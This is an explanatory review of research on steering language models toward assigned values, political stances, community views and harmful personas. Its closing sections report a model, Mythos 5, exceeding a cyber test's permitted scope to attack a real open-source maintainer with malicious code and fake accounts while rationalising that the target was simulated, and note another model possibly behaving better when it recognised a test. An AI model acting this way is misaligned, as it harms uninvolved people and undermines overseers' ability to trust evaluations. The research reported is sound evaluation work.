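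Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, reached only 58.9% on the moral benchmark with the same method. On a second benchmark, about qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, using the larger model raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.4%. Model size therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on the moral benchmark. The main obstacle may be the labels, because each depends on how three people read a short reply, and changing one annotation can make a different reply correct.

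### Finding the relevant value in a long profile

A real user's profile might contain hundreds of facts, most of them irrelevant to any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out the relevant ones. It covered two reward models, which score candidate answers when developers train other models, and four ordinary language models acting as judges. Each simulated user had about 200 value statements, based on a World Values Survey respondent's answers, and four style preferences, such as for warm or cold answers. The model had to choose which of two answers the user would prefer. Combining 288 profiles, 24 questions and several versions of the answers produced 165,888 pairs.

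The best model chose correctly about 75% of the time with the full profile, while accuracy with only the relevant facts was over 99%. Ghate and colleagues interpret this gap as a failure to pick out relevant information. That is plausible, but it may not explain the whole gap. They kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 made every choice correctly from the relevant facts alone, which guaranteed a near-perfect score. GPT-4.1 was also not one of the six models tested with full profiles, so some of the 25-point gap could come from using weaker models.

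Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the prompt contained the user's values, but it didn't help every model. In one example, the user thought God was unimportant but favored traditional norms for children. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini chose the answer that affirmed faith. When it reasoned first, it picked out the statement about God and chose the more secular answer.

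When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models favored style, by about 33 points on average. They still did so when the prompt contained four statements about each, so the length of the value profile wasn't the cause. If a steerability test uses a model with this bias as a judge, the judge may reward a reply for sounding like the assigned person even if the reply reaches the wrong conclusion.

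### Applying a value or copying the expected answer

A model can reach the expected answer without using the assigned value. Suppose a bank turns down people who have just started a job, and a model turns down foreign workers. If these are mostly the same people, the model's decisions will mostly match the bank's, but for a different reason.

Reading the model's explanation is only a partial check. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could infer a model's answer from the scenario and the model's reasoning, without seeing the assigned perspective. It could do so for about 96% of GPT-4.1's answers on both datasets. For the reward-trained Llama 3 8B, which was more accurate than GPT-4.1, the figures were only 77% on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA. The researchers read 20 of the Value Kaleidoscope mismatches, and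 in all of them the reasoning covered more than one point of view, which hid the final choice. So reasoning that fits the answer isn't a sign of accuracy. It also doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning, because a model could write a persuasive case for an answer it would have given anyway.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, looked at decisions instead of explanations. They treated an organization's past decisions as the perspective to adopt and estimated how much weight the organization gave to each fact about a case. They did the same for each model's decisions, then compared the two lists of weights:

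$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert \, \lVert\beta_{\text{model}}\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the same relative weights, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite weights. The method can't detect facts that the researchers left out, or facts that matter only in combination.

The first test used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial. By default, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Telling a model which facts the court weighted most heavily raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions more accurately (correlation 0.85), so accuracy in this test was a fairly good guide to whether a model had adopted the court's approach.

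In the second test, on German consumer credit, DeepSeek-V3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4 mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Weller and Barkett cite this as a case of similar results hiding different policies. They are right, but the example is not very strong evidence, because half of the applicants in the sample were good risks, so a model that rejected everyone would also score 50%. All five models scored near that level, so none predicted the bank's decisions successfully.

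After learning the bank's weights, the models relied more on the applicant's checking account, whose share of the weight rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the length of the loan, which rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The bank had also given weight to whether someone was a foreign worker, but four of the five models relied on this less than before. Part of the fall may be because the weights are relative, so some had to shrink as others grew, but Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 0.15 to 0.03 is large. Haiku also misleadingly rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. The models had adopted only some of the bank's policy, which would not have been clear from their accuracy or their explanations.

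### What a prompted value changes inside a model

Research on models' internals suggests that prompting a model with a value draws on the model's concept of that value, but also makes the model follow the prompt's wording more closely. For *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected replies to real user queries with and without a system prompt assigning a Schwartz value. In each condition, they averaged the model's internal activations over replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average over replies that didn't. This gave a default "value vector" and a prompted one. Adding either vector to the activations while the model answers makes it express the value more.

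The two vectors partly overlapped, and the shared part placed the ten values in an arrangement similar to Schwartz's circle. That is hard to explain if the prompt only makes the model repeat a word. To see what was left without the overlap, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other. The table gives the average increase in value scores for Qwen2.5 7B across five languages:

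| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free replies (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the default vector lost most of its own. In free replies, their effects were almost the same. Multiple-choice questionnaires may therefore make a prompted value look stronger than it would in conversation.

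The difference between the prompted and default vectors pointed in a similar direction across the ten values. Adding that direction also made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, so it seems to represent a general tendency to comply. The prompted vectors led to less varied wording. For achievement, frequent words included "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted vector, but "work" and "project" with the default one.

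The experiments used fairly small models, but a narrow vocabulary could affect any model's scores. A judge that ranks texts by how strongly they support security will probably put a reply that repeats the definition of security near the top. A subtler reply, in which someone checks the locks before answering, may score lower even though it portrays the value better.

### Effects on related values

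Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering toward one value also affects its neighbors and opposites as Schwartz's circle predicts. They studied methods that change a model's activations, and used a version of the circle with 20 values, spaced 18° apart. If two values are $k$ steps apart by the shorter route, the theory predicts a similarity of

$$T = \cos(k \times 18^\circ),$$

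which is about 0.95 for neighbors and −1 for opposites. The researchers compared these predictions with the similarities between the directions in which each method moved the model's activations.

One family of methods finds a direction by comparing activations for answers that express a value with activations for neutral answers. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, these methods' correlations with the circle ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. A second family searches for any change that makes the model choose the desired answer. Its correlations were 0.03 to 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero, although it produced the target value about as well.

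The difference also appeared in behavior. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. In the first family, compatible values tended to rise and opposing ones to fall, but the second showed almost no such pattern. A test that scored only the target value would have rated the two families about equally.

These experiments didn't use prompts, so they don't show how well prompted values fit the circle. A tester could measure this by assigning one value at a time and scoring every reply on all the others. Chat models may do worse than base models on such a test. The best method's correlation with the circle fell from 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version.

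## Results for political stances and online communities

Larger models can usually adopt a political stance assigned in a prompt, though they follow some parts of a stance better than others, and how far they move depends heavily on where they start. Most of these tests check whether a model's answers fall in the right region of a political map, without comparing them to the answers of people who hold the stance. The tests are therefore better at measuring how far a model's answers shift than how closely they match those people's views.

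### Five personas on the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to their eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with no persona, then with five: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. For each statement, they checked which side the model's likeliest answer fell on. Every statement has two answers on each side, so a model that ignores the content scores 50%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, did exactly that under every persona. The table averages the other seven:

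| Persona | Economic answers on the left | Social answers on the libertarian side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 63% |
| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% |
| Libertarian right | 32% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 52% |
| Authoritarian right | 38% | 33% |
| Centrist | 60% | 63% |

By default, the models leaned left and libertarian. The authoritarian-right persona caused the largest total shift, even though it opposes their default on both axes. The authoritarian left was the hardest stance to reach. Models given that persona gave more left-wing economic answers, as requested, but their social answers stayed slightly libertarian.

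With the persona, all seven models gave a larger share of authoritarian answers than they did by default, but most stayed below 50%. Gemma 3 27B went from 30% to 53%. Debevc and colleagues describe the result as a failure to move most models in the authoritarian direction because they use 50% as their benchmark.

Refusals don't explain the shortfall. When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social questions. Some of the supposedly wrong answers look reasonable. As an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because it preferred rehabilitation. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but plenty of real authoritarian socialists would presumably reject racial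 superiority too. Debevc and colleagues list the questionnaire's coding as one possible cause, alongside training data and safety training, but their experiment can't separate the three. Answers from real people with authoritarian left-wing views would help check the coding.

The centrist persona mostly made answers milder. Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of economic statements by default and on 21% as a centrist. The share of its economic answers on the left fell much less, from 71% to 64%. A tester who looked only at the model's average position could mistake the milder answers for a change of opinion.

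Personas also affected other tasks. In a small test of 30 debate topics, the models labeled the sentiment toward each topic's target as positive or negative. Ideological personas lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while the centrist persona lowered it by about 3. The personas had a modest effect on hate-speech detection.

### Labels and full descriptions

Debevc and colleagues wrote each persona both as a short label and as a several-sentence description of its economic and social principles. Descriptions moved the larger models further toward the economic extremes than labels did. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, labels and descriptions worked about equally well.

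The larger models' positions could shift a lot. Gemma 3 12B's default economic position was −2.73 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). It moved to −7.42 as a Marxist and to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. But a more extreme answer isn't necessarily more faithful, since many people who favor free markets would score well below +7.

Labels can also move a model in the wrong direction. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), the label "right-authoritarian" moved every model as intended. "Left-libertarian" worked on Llama 3.1 8B and on all models with at least 70 billion parameters, but it moved Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B to the right. On economics, Qwen2.5 7B's rightward shift under the left-libertarian label was larger, relative to its spread, than its shift under the right-authoritarian label.

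One way to test for overshooting is to request a stance at several strengths. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes 12 personas in 70 to 250 words each, ranging from moderate to radical or hardline. The moderate descriptions use hedged language and the strongest use absolute language, so a model could pass by copying the prompt's tone. A stricter test would describe a radical position in calm language.

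Small additions to a prompt can also shift answers regardless of the persona. Some of Debevc and colleagues' prompts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the version with written reasoning and no persona, this instruction raised agreement with the racial-superiority statement by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. When models were assigned a persona, the instruction clearly helped them follow it in 18 of 48 comparisons and clearly hurt in 15. This mixed result makes sense because following a persona requires disagreeing with some statements, and the instruction encourages agreement.

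### Easier to steer in one direction

Miehling and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer away from a trait than toward it. They tested six small models from 2024 on 32 traits, including "politically liberal" and "politically conservative". After a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved on average 0.22 of the scale when steered toward a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. More statements usually increased the effect, and the more capable models needed fewer of them.

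On the political traits, this asymmetry may simply reflect the models' defaults. With no steering, all six models answered in the liberal direction 92% to 99% of the time on the liberal trait, which left almost no room to become more liberal. On the conservative trait, they answered in the conservative direction 50% to 67% of the time. (The two figures can add up to more than 100% because each trait has its own statements, and a model can agree with both kinds.) The table compares the average movement on political traits with the room that these defaults left:

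| Model | Toward the trait: movement / room | Away from it: movement / room |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.76 |
| Granite 7B | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| Granite 13B | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.77 |

The two Llama models and Granite 7B moved about three times as far away from the traits as toward them, but they also had more than three times as much room to move away. Relative to the room available in each direction, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 7B moved about equally both ways, while Llama 3 8B and Granite 13B moved more toward the traits. So these figures don't show that the models resist becoming more liberal or more conservative. The calculation is approximate because it uses average defaults, and it doesn't cover the other 30 traits.

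### Why the starting point matters

Two models can have opposite political defaults. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US congressional and governors' races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

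Suppose a tester now tells both models to choose as a loyal Republican voter would, and counts the Republican picks. If both models ignored the instruction, Grok would still score 92% and GPT about 3%, so the final score would make Grok look more steerable. If both followed it perfectly, GPT would move about 97 points and Grok only 8, and measuring movement would make GPT look more steerable. Both advantages reverse when the assigned voter is a loyal Democrat, so a fair comparison needs both stances.

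The models' default answers depend on how they are tested. Convovo queried the models through their APIs, while the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. In a follow-up on 30 races without web search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to pick in the other five races. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three, so its Republican lean in the main test seems to have come largely from what it found by searching the web. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Some of that text could have affected the answers, so even a prompt with no persona may not show a model's default free of other influences.

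Grok's results differ when questions don't force a choice. *The Washington Post* tested four chatbots in June 2026. According to *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, Grok gave left-leaning answers 40% of the time and right-leaning ones 33% of the time. ChatGPT leaned left in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave balanced answers 93% of the time.

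People also perceive a left-leaning default. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* covers a 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution in which users judged 24 models' answers on 30 political topics. On average, they saw some left-wing slant in every model. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users found the answers more neutral, so a prompt can reduce a default lean without assigning an opposing stance.

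### Stances inferred from the user

A chatbot may also adjust its answers to the politics it has inferred from a user, without being asked. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested this with 160 US ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, from October 31 to November 3, 2026. Each participant's own account received the same election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory.

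With memory on, answers moved slightly toward the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican figure alone could be due to chance. An answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and its sources and tone barely changed. The researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

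When Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election, the shift toward the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, no longer clearly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.07). ChatGPT named a preferred candidate more often, in 34 of 616 answers to voting-advice questions compared with 2 of 576 before. It did this equally often with memory on and off, so personalization doesn't explain the increase.

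A test of assigned stances can't detect this kind of adjustment, because it asks the model to adopt a stance and counts movement toward that stance as success. Princeton's participants asked for information about candidates and the news, never for a Democrat's or a Republican's version. A model could play any partisan perfectly on request but otherwise give every user the same facts, or it could be bad at role-play and still slant its answers toward each user. Most steerability tests also start from an empty conversation, so the model has no history from which to infer anything about the user.

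A tester can measure both abilities by asking the same factual questions under two separate conditions, "answer as a Republican" and "I'm a Republican". The first prompt should change the answers to questions that Republicans answer differently from other people. Whether the second should change any answers depends on what the user asked for.

Even in the default condition, a model's answers may depend on what it infers about the asker. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared prompts that implied different askers. Describing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student shifted the answers by at most 0.035 on the paper's scale, while a partisan cue shifted them by 0.47. When the researchers asked models which answer the default asker would prefer, the models chose one associated with Democrats 75% of the time. Some of the left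 lean that audits find may therefore come from a model's inference about who is running the audit.

### Contrasting communities on Reddit

Unlike a political map, an online community provides a written record of what its members say. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree or r/atheism and r/Christianity. For each topic that a pair shared, the researchers gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each community, without the communities' names. GPT-4o then wrote four-option questions that the two communities would answer differently, and chose each community's answer. The researchers tested 13 models on the resulting 5,552 questions.

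The best models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. These figures aren't directly comparable because the "experts", four volunteers who knew Reddit well, chose between two options instead of four, and the researchers dropped answers about communities the volunteers didn't know. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the models scored 0.53 and the humans 0.62. But Chen and colleagues also give the human figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which already corrects for chance agreement. The human lead on this scale could therefore be between 0.09 and 0.28.

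Both scores use GPT-4o's reading of 50 comments as the reference, rather than answers that community members gave to these questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor models that resemble GPT-4o. The reference also gives each community a single correct answer, even where members disagree.

Nearly all the models did better with 12 sample answers from the community on the same topic than with no context or with samples on other topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with only the community's name, perhaps because they had already learned more about these communities in training. The samples may have made the task too easy. GPT-4o wrote three of the 12 in the same pass as the test question, from the same comments, so a model could sometimes find the answer in those samples.

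Top models scored above 70% on diet and religion, while all models did worse on music and technology. On abortion, Qwen2.5 32B scored 81% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28%, which is barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the easier subjects have clear norms and polarized language, whereas fans of classical and electronic music differ mainly in taste. A model could do well on the easier subjects by knowing only the best-known fact about each group, such as that vegans object to eating meat. A harder test would ask about a community's less well-known views, or about matters on which its members disagree.

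## Does a good score mean a model can be steered toward harmful values?

A good score on ordinary perspectives is only weak evidence that a model can be steered toward harmful values. Adopting an assigned perspective is partly a general skill, so a model that answers well as a Marxist or a traditionalist will often answer fairly well as someone who cares nothing for other people. But some models refuse harmful roles, and what a model writes in a role is a poor predictor of what it will do.

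A "harmful" value here is one that involves wishing other people ill or not caring what happens to them. Ordinary values can also lead to harm, but that is a separate risk.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model scores well when a tester steers it toward tradition and toward independence. Would it also follow a prompt to answer as a person who enjoys cruelty? It would if a single ability serves every target, so that a model able to play a traditionalist can play a sadist as well. It would not if training blocks some targets and leaves the rest open. Or perhaps a role changes what a model says without changing what it is willing to do. The three possibilities predict different results:

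| Explanation | Answers in a harmful role | Requests for harmful help in that role |
|---|---|---|
| One ability serves every target | Follows the role as well as it follows harmless ones | Helps |
| Training blocks some targets | Follows it much less well, often with refusals | Refuses |
| Roles change only what the model says | Follows the role as well as it follows harmless ones | Refuses |

Different explanations may hold for different models, and a block may be partial. Most steerability tests can't show which explanation holds for a given model, because they assign only perspectives that a developer would be happy for a model to adopt.

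### Moving against benevolence and universalism

The negative steering in Kim and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison between models. Its prompts told ten models to reject values, including benevolence and universalism. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by how far they moved:

| Models | Told to hold a value | Told to reject a value |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 | Large shifts | Large shifts, including against benevolence and universalism |
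| Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral 3.1 | Clear shifts | Moderate shifts, depending on the value |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Phi-4 | Limited shifts | Hardly any shift against benevolence or universalism |

The models that moved most in one direction also moved most in the other, which is some evidence for a single ability. But the researchers used both directions to form the groups, so some of that agreement comes from the grouping itself. A better test would rank the models separately by their shifts toward harmless values and by their shifts against benevolence, then compare the two rankings.

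Comparing values is more informative. In the smaller test, a prompt to reject benevolence lowered its average score to −3.3 on a scale from −10 to +10, while a prompt to reject conformity left that value at 4.7. If training generally blocked harmful targets, we would expect benevolence to be the harder one to lower, because rejecting the welfare of one's family and friends usually does more damage than rejecting conformity. The comparison is imperfect because conformity also covers not harming others, and an average can hide a few models that weren't steered. Still, the result is evidence against a general block in models of that generation.

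The replies that earned these scores were not especially dangerous. In one published example, the prompt describes a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, then poses the five-value prompt's choice between charity and a luxury. Gemini, Gemma, GLM-4, GPT-4.1, Grok and Mistral all kept the luxury, and some replies expressed open contempt for people who need help. Many people with ordinary values would keep it too. A low benevolence score means that a reply sounds uncaring, which is much less serious than helping someone hurt their family.

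The ten models were current in 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The results help us judge whether a model that can be steered toward harmless values can also be steered toward harmful ones, but they don't show how today's Claude or Grok would respond.

### What refusals add

Kim and colleagues also counted refusals using an automated evaluator from a safety benchmark. Models refused most often when prompted to strongly reject a value, and fairly rarely when prompted to hold one. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss refused comparatively often, while Grok 4 was among the models that refused least. Refusal rates differed most for benevolence and universalism, where Claude's rate exceeded other models' by more than 20% and Phi-4's was among the lowest.

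Claude and Phi-4 barely moved against these values, but apparently for different reasons. In the charity example, Claude declined the role because it could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones. Phi-4 didn't decline, but it treated the prompt as a request for advice instead of playing the role, and suggested dividing the money between the charity and the luxury.

Kim and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the two models differ in safety training. That reading fits Claude's behavior naturally, but Phi-4's behavior is harder to interpret. A developer can train a model to give a balanced answer instead of refusing, so a low refusal rate doesn't rule out a safeguard. Phi-4 may also just be bad at playing this kind of person.

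Qwen3's reply looks more like a plain mistake. It gave the money to charity and explained that its values required it to act against the interests of people close to it. The assigned value shaped this explanation, but the model still made the generous choice.

Refusals can also make an average steering gain misleading. Suppose two models score +6 on benevolence by default, and a prompt tells them to reject it. Model A refuses half the time, and its refusals score +6 because they defend caring about others. The rest of the time it follows the prompt and scores −6, so its average is 0. Model B never refuses, but always gives a neutral reply that scores 0. Both models have a gain of −6, but only A expresses hostility to benevolence. A tester can distinguish them by reporting the refusal rate and the average gain among non-refusals. The results for gpt-oss may partly reflect such a mix of refusal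 and compliance, since it refused comparatively often and its average score still moved moderately.

A drop in refusals doesn't mean that steering has worked better. Most models refused less when given sample texts, but the sample texts also made the largest shifts smaller.

### Failing at harmless roles

Models also fail at roles that no safety policy would forbid. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models math problems and used an ordinary system prompt to tell them to act as a strong or a weak student. They also ran Miehling and colleagues' trait test with five steering statements in the prompt. The first column below is the sum of that test's positive and negative steerability indices. A model that reaches both ends of every trait scores 1.

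| Model | Trait steering | Correct as a strong student | Correct as a weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.92 | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.93 | 89.0% | 19.0% |

Qwen2.5 32B and Olmo score almost the same on traits, but when playing a weak student, Qwen still solved nearly every problem, while Olmo failed most of them. A good trait score therefore doesn't predict how a model will play a struggling student, and it seems unlikely to predict how the model will play a sadist.

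A model can express a trait just by accepting or rejecting short statements, but to play a weak student it has to make mistakes while working through a problem, which goes against what training rewarded. Olmo's 19% isn't necessarily the more faithful result, because the test has no real students to compare it with.

Dong and colleagues blame the training that makes models helpful and articulate, which leaves them with a default assistant role that is hard to suppress. Their other tests showed the same difficulty. When prompts told the models to write like people aged six and up, they missed the target reading level by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades on average. When prompts told them to act as a specialist assistant and decline questions outside their field, they declined only 18% to 66% of ordinary off-topic questions.

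In that last test, the pull toward the assistant role made models answer questions they should have refused. This pull may keep a model from sounding cruel, but it isn't a safety feature in itself, because it can also stop the model from following a restriction.

Weak negative steering can therefore mean that a safeguard is working or that the model has trouble leaving its default role. A harmless control can help to separate the two. Let $m_h$ be the share of the requested shift that a model makes toward a harmful target, and $m_c$ the share that it makes toward a harmless target equally far from its default. The difference,

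$$R = m_c - m_h,$$

measures how selective its resistance is. Suppose two models each make only 10% of the shift toward rejecting benevolence. If one makes 90% of the shift toward rejecting novelty, its $R$ is 0.8, which suggests that something specific holds it back from the harmful target. If the other makes 15% of that shift, its $R$ is 0.05, and it probably can't reject any value convincingly. The control should call for the same kind of answer as the harmful target, since yes-or-no statements and worked solutions gave such different results.

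Even with a good control, a large $R$ doesn't prove that developers built a safeguard, because the training text may contain more convincing examples of one kind of person than of another. In Debevc and colleagues' study, for instance, models played authoritarian rightists better than authoritarian leftists, and refusals didn't explain the gap.

The distinction also matters for later versions. If a model can't play cruel people only because it is bad at role-play in general, the next version may lose that protection when its role-play improves.

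### Harmful personas in 2023 and 2026

In early versions of ChatGPT, a persona could remove much of the model's restraint. In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, assigned 90 personas to the model then behind it, gpt-3.5-turbo. They asked for remarks, mostly negative ones, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automated tool rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating out of five replies for each persona and subject. They separately measured how often the model responded at all when a question invited a toxic answer:

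| Persona | Chance of responding | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Dictators (15 historical figures) | 0.86 | 0.40 |

With "a bad person", the model almost always responded, and its replies were more than five times as toxic as with no persona. The persona "a normal person" contains nothing hostile, yet it nearly tripled the chance of a response while hardly changing toxicity. So leaving the assistant role seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the persona's character then determined how toxic the replies were. This fits the idea that a model uses the same ability to adopt every target, though the model tested is now long out of date.

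Toxic answers weren't necessarily faithful to the persona, though. Many of the personas were real people, and Deshpande and colleagues found that the model's opinion of a person strongly influenced how toxic its replies were. With the boxer Muhammad Ali as the persona, toxicity was about three times the default. That result reflects ChatGPT's idea of Ali, so a tester who counted it as successful steering would be giving credit for a caricature. The researchers also warn that such output could be defamatory.

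A newer experiment had different results. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) assigned an evil persona to Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that moved furthest in Kim and colleagues' study. The prompt described a man who enjoys suffering and wants to help people do damage. The researchers also studied the model's internals, but their results from prompting alone already distinguish several things that a single steerability score would combine.

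First, they offered the model pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary questions, math problems and harmful requests. They used the choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred each task, with and without the persona. The correlation between the two sets of preferences was −0.146. It would have been near 1 if the persona had changed nothing, and −1 if it had completely reversed the preferences. The model's usual preferences had therefore mostly disappeared, but they hadn't been reversed.

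Next, the researchers asked the model questions about itself, which gave it nothing harmful to refuse, and had another model rate how evil its answers were. The average rating was 3.14 with the persona and about 1, the bottom of the scale, without it. The persona clearly affected the tone, but not every time. When asked what makes a meaningful life, for example, the model refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy, growth and contributing to the world.

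Finally, the researchers made harmful requests while the persona was in place. The model complied with none of them, even though the persona had changed its choices and tone.

Of the three explanations, this result best fits the one in which roles change what a model says but not what it does. Training also seems to have blocked part of the role, since the model refused to discuss a meaningful life in character. But the experiment covered one model with one openly cruel persona, and other roles might produce a different pattern. The "help" was also only text, so testers need to give a model tools to learn what it does when its output has consequences.

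### Stated views and actions

A model's questionnaire answers in an assigned role are weak evidence of how it would behave. The model only has to work out what such a person would choose, and the choice has no consequences. Even in simple tasks, an assigned stance can matter less than it does on a questionnaire. In Debevc and colleagues' study, for example, personas had a modest effect on hate-speech detection, smaller than the effect of model size or of the group a post targeted.

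Conversely, a model can give a reassuring answer and then do something harmful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a serious case after running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, a model took actions on the live internet against real people or organizations, which the test did not permit. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

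In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer noticed and refused.

Mythos 5 was trying to finish a difficult task, and nobody had told it to adopt a harmful value. During the attack it referred to its targets as "personas", so one explanation is that it mistook real people for part of the exercise.

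In October 2026, the institute published an experiment that tested this explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the record of the incident up to the moment before the attack. They condensed it into the kind of summary that models use to keep track of long tasks. They then made up to 16 edits to the summary, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. From each version, they did two separate things:

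1. They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.
2. They asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules of the test allowed it.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

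Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its recognizing the test.

Models also varied a lot in how often they attacked. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13%.

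These results call for caution. The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this while working on the task was right. The researchers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The size of the gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between answer and action.

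Mythos 5 suspected a simulation, but that doesn't excuse its reasoning. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning.

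Another part of the explanation may be that the models often didn't consider harm. They reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A long technical task doesn't force a model to consider harm the way a direct question does. A values questionnaire is like the direct question, because every item raises the relevant value. It may therefore measure what a model says about a value when asked, but not whether the model would consider that value without being asked.

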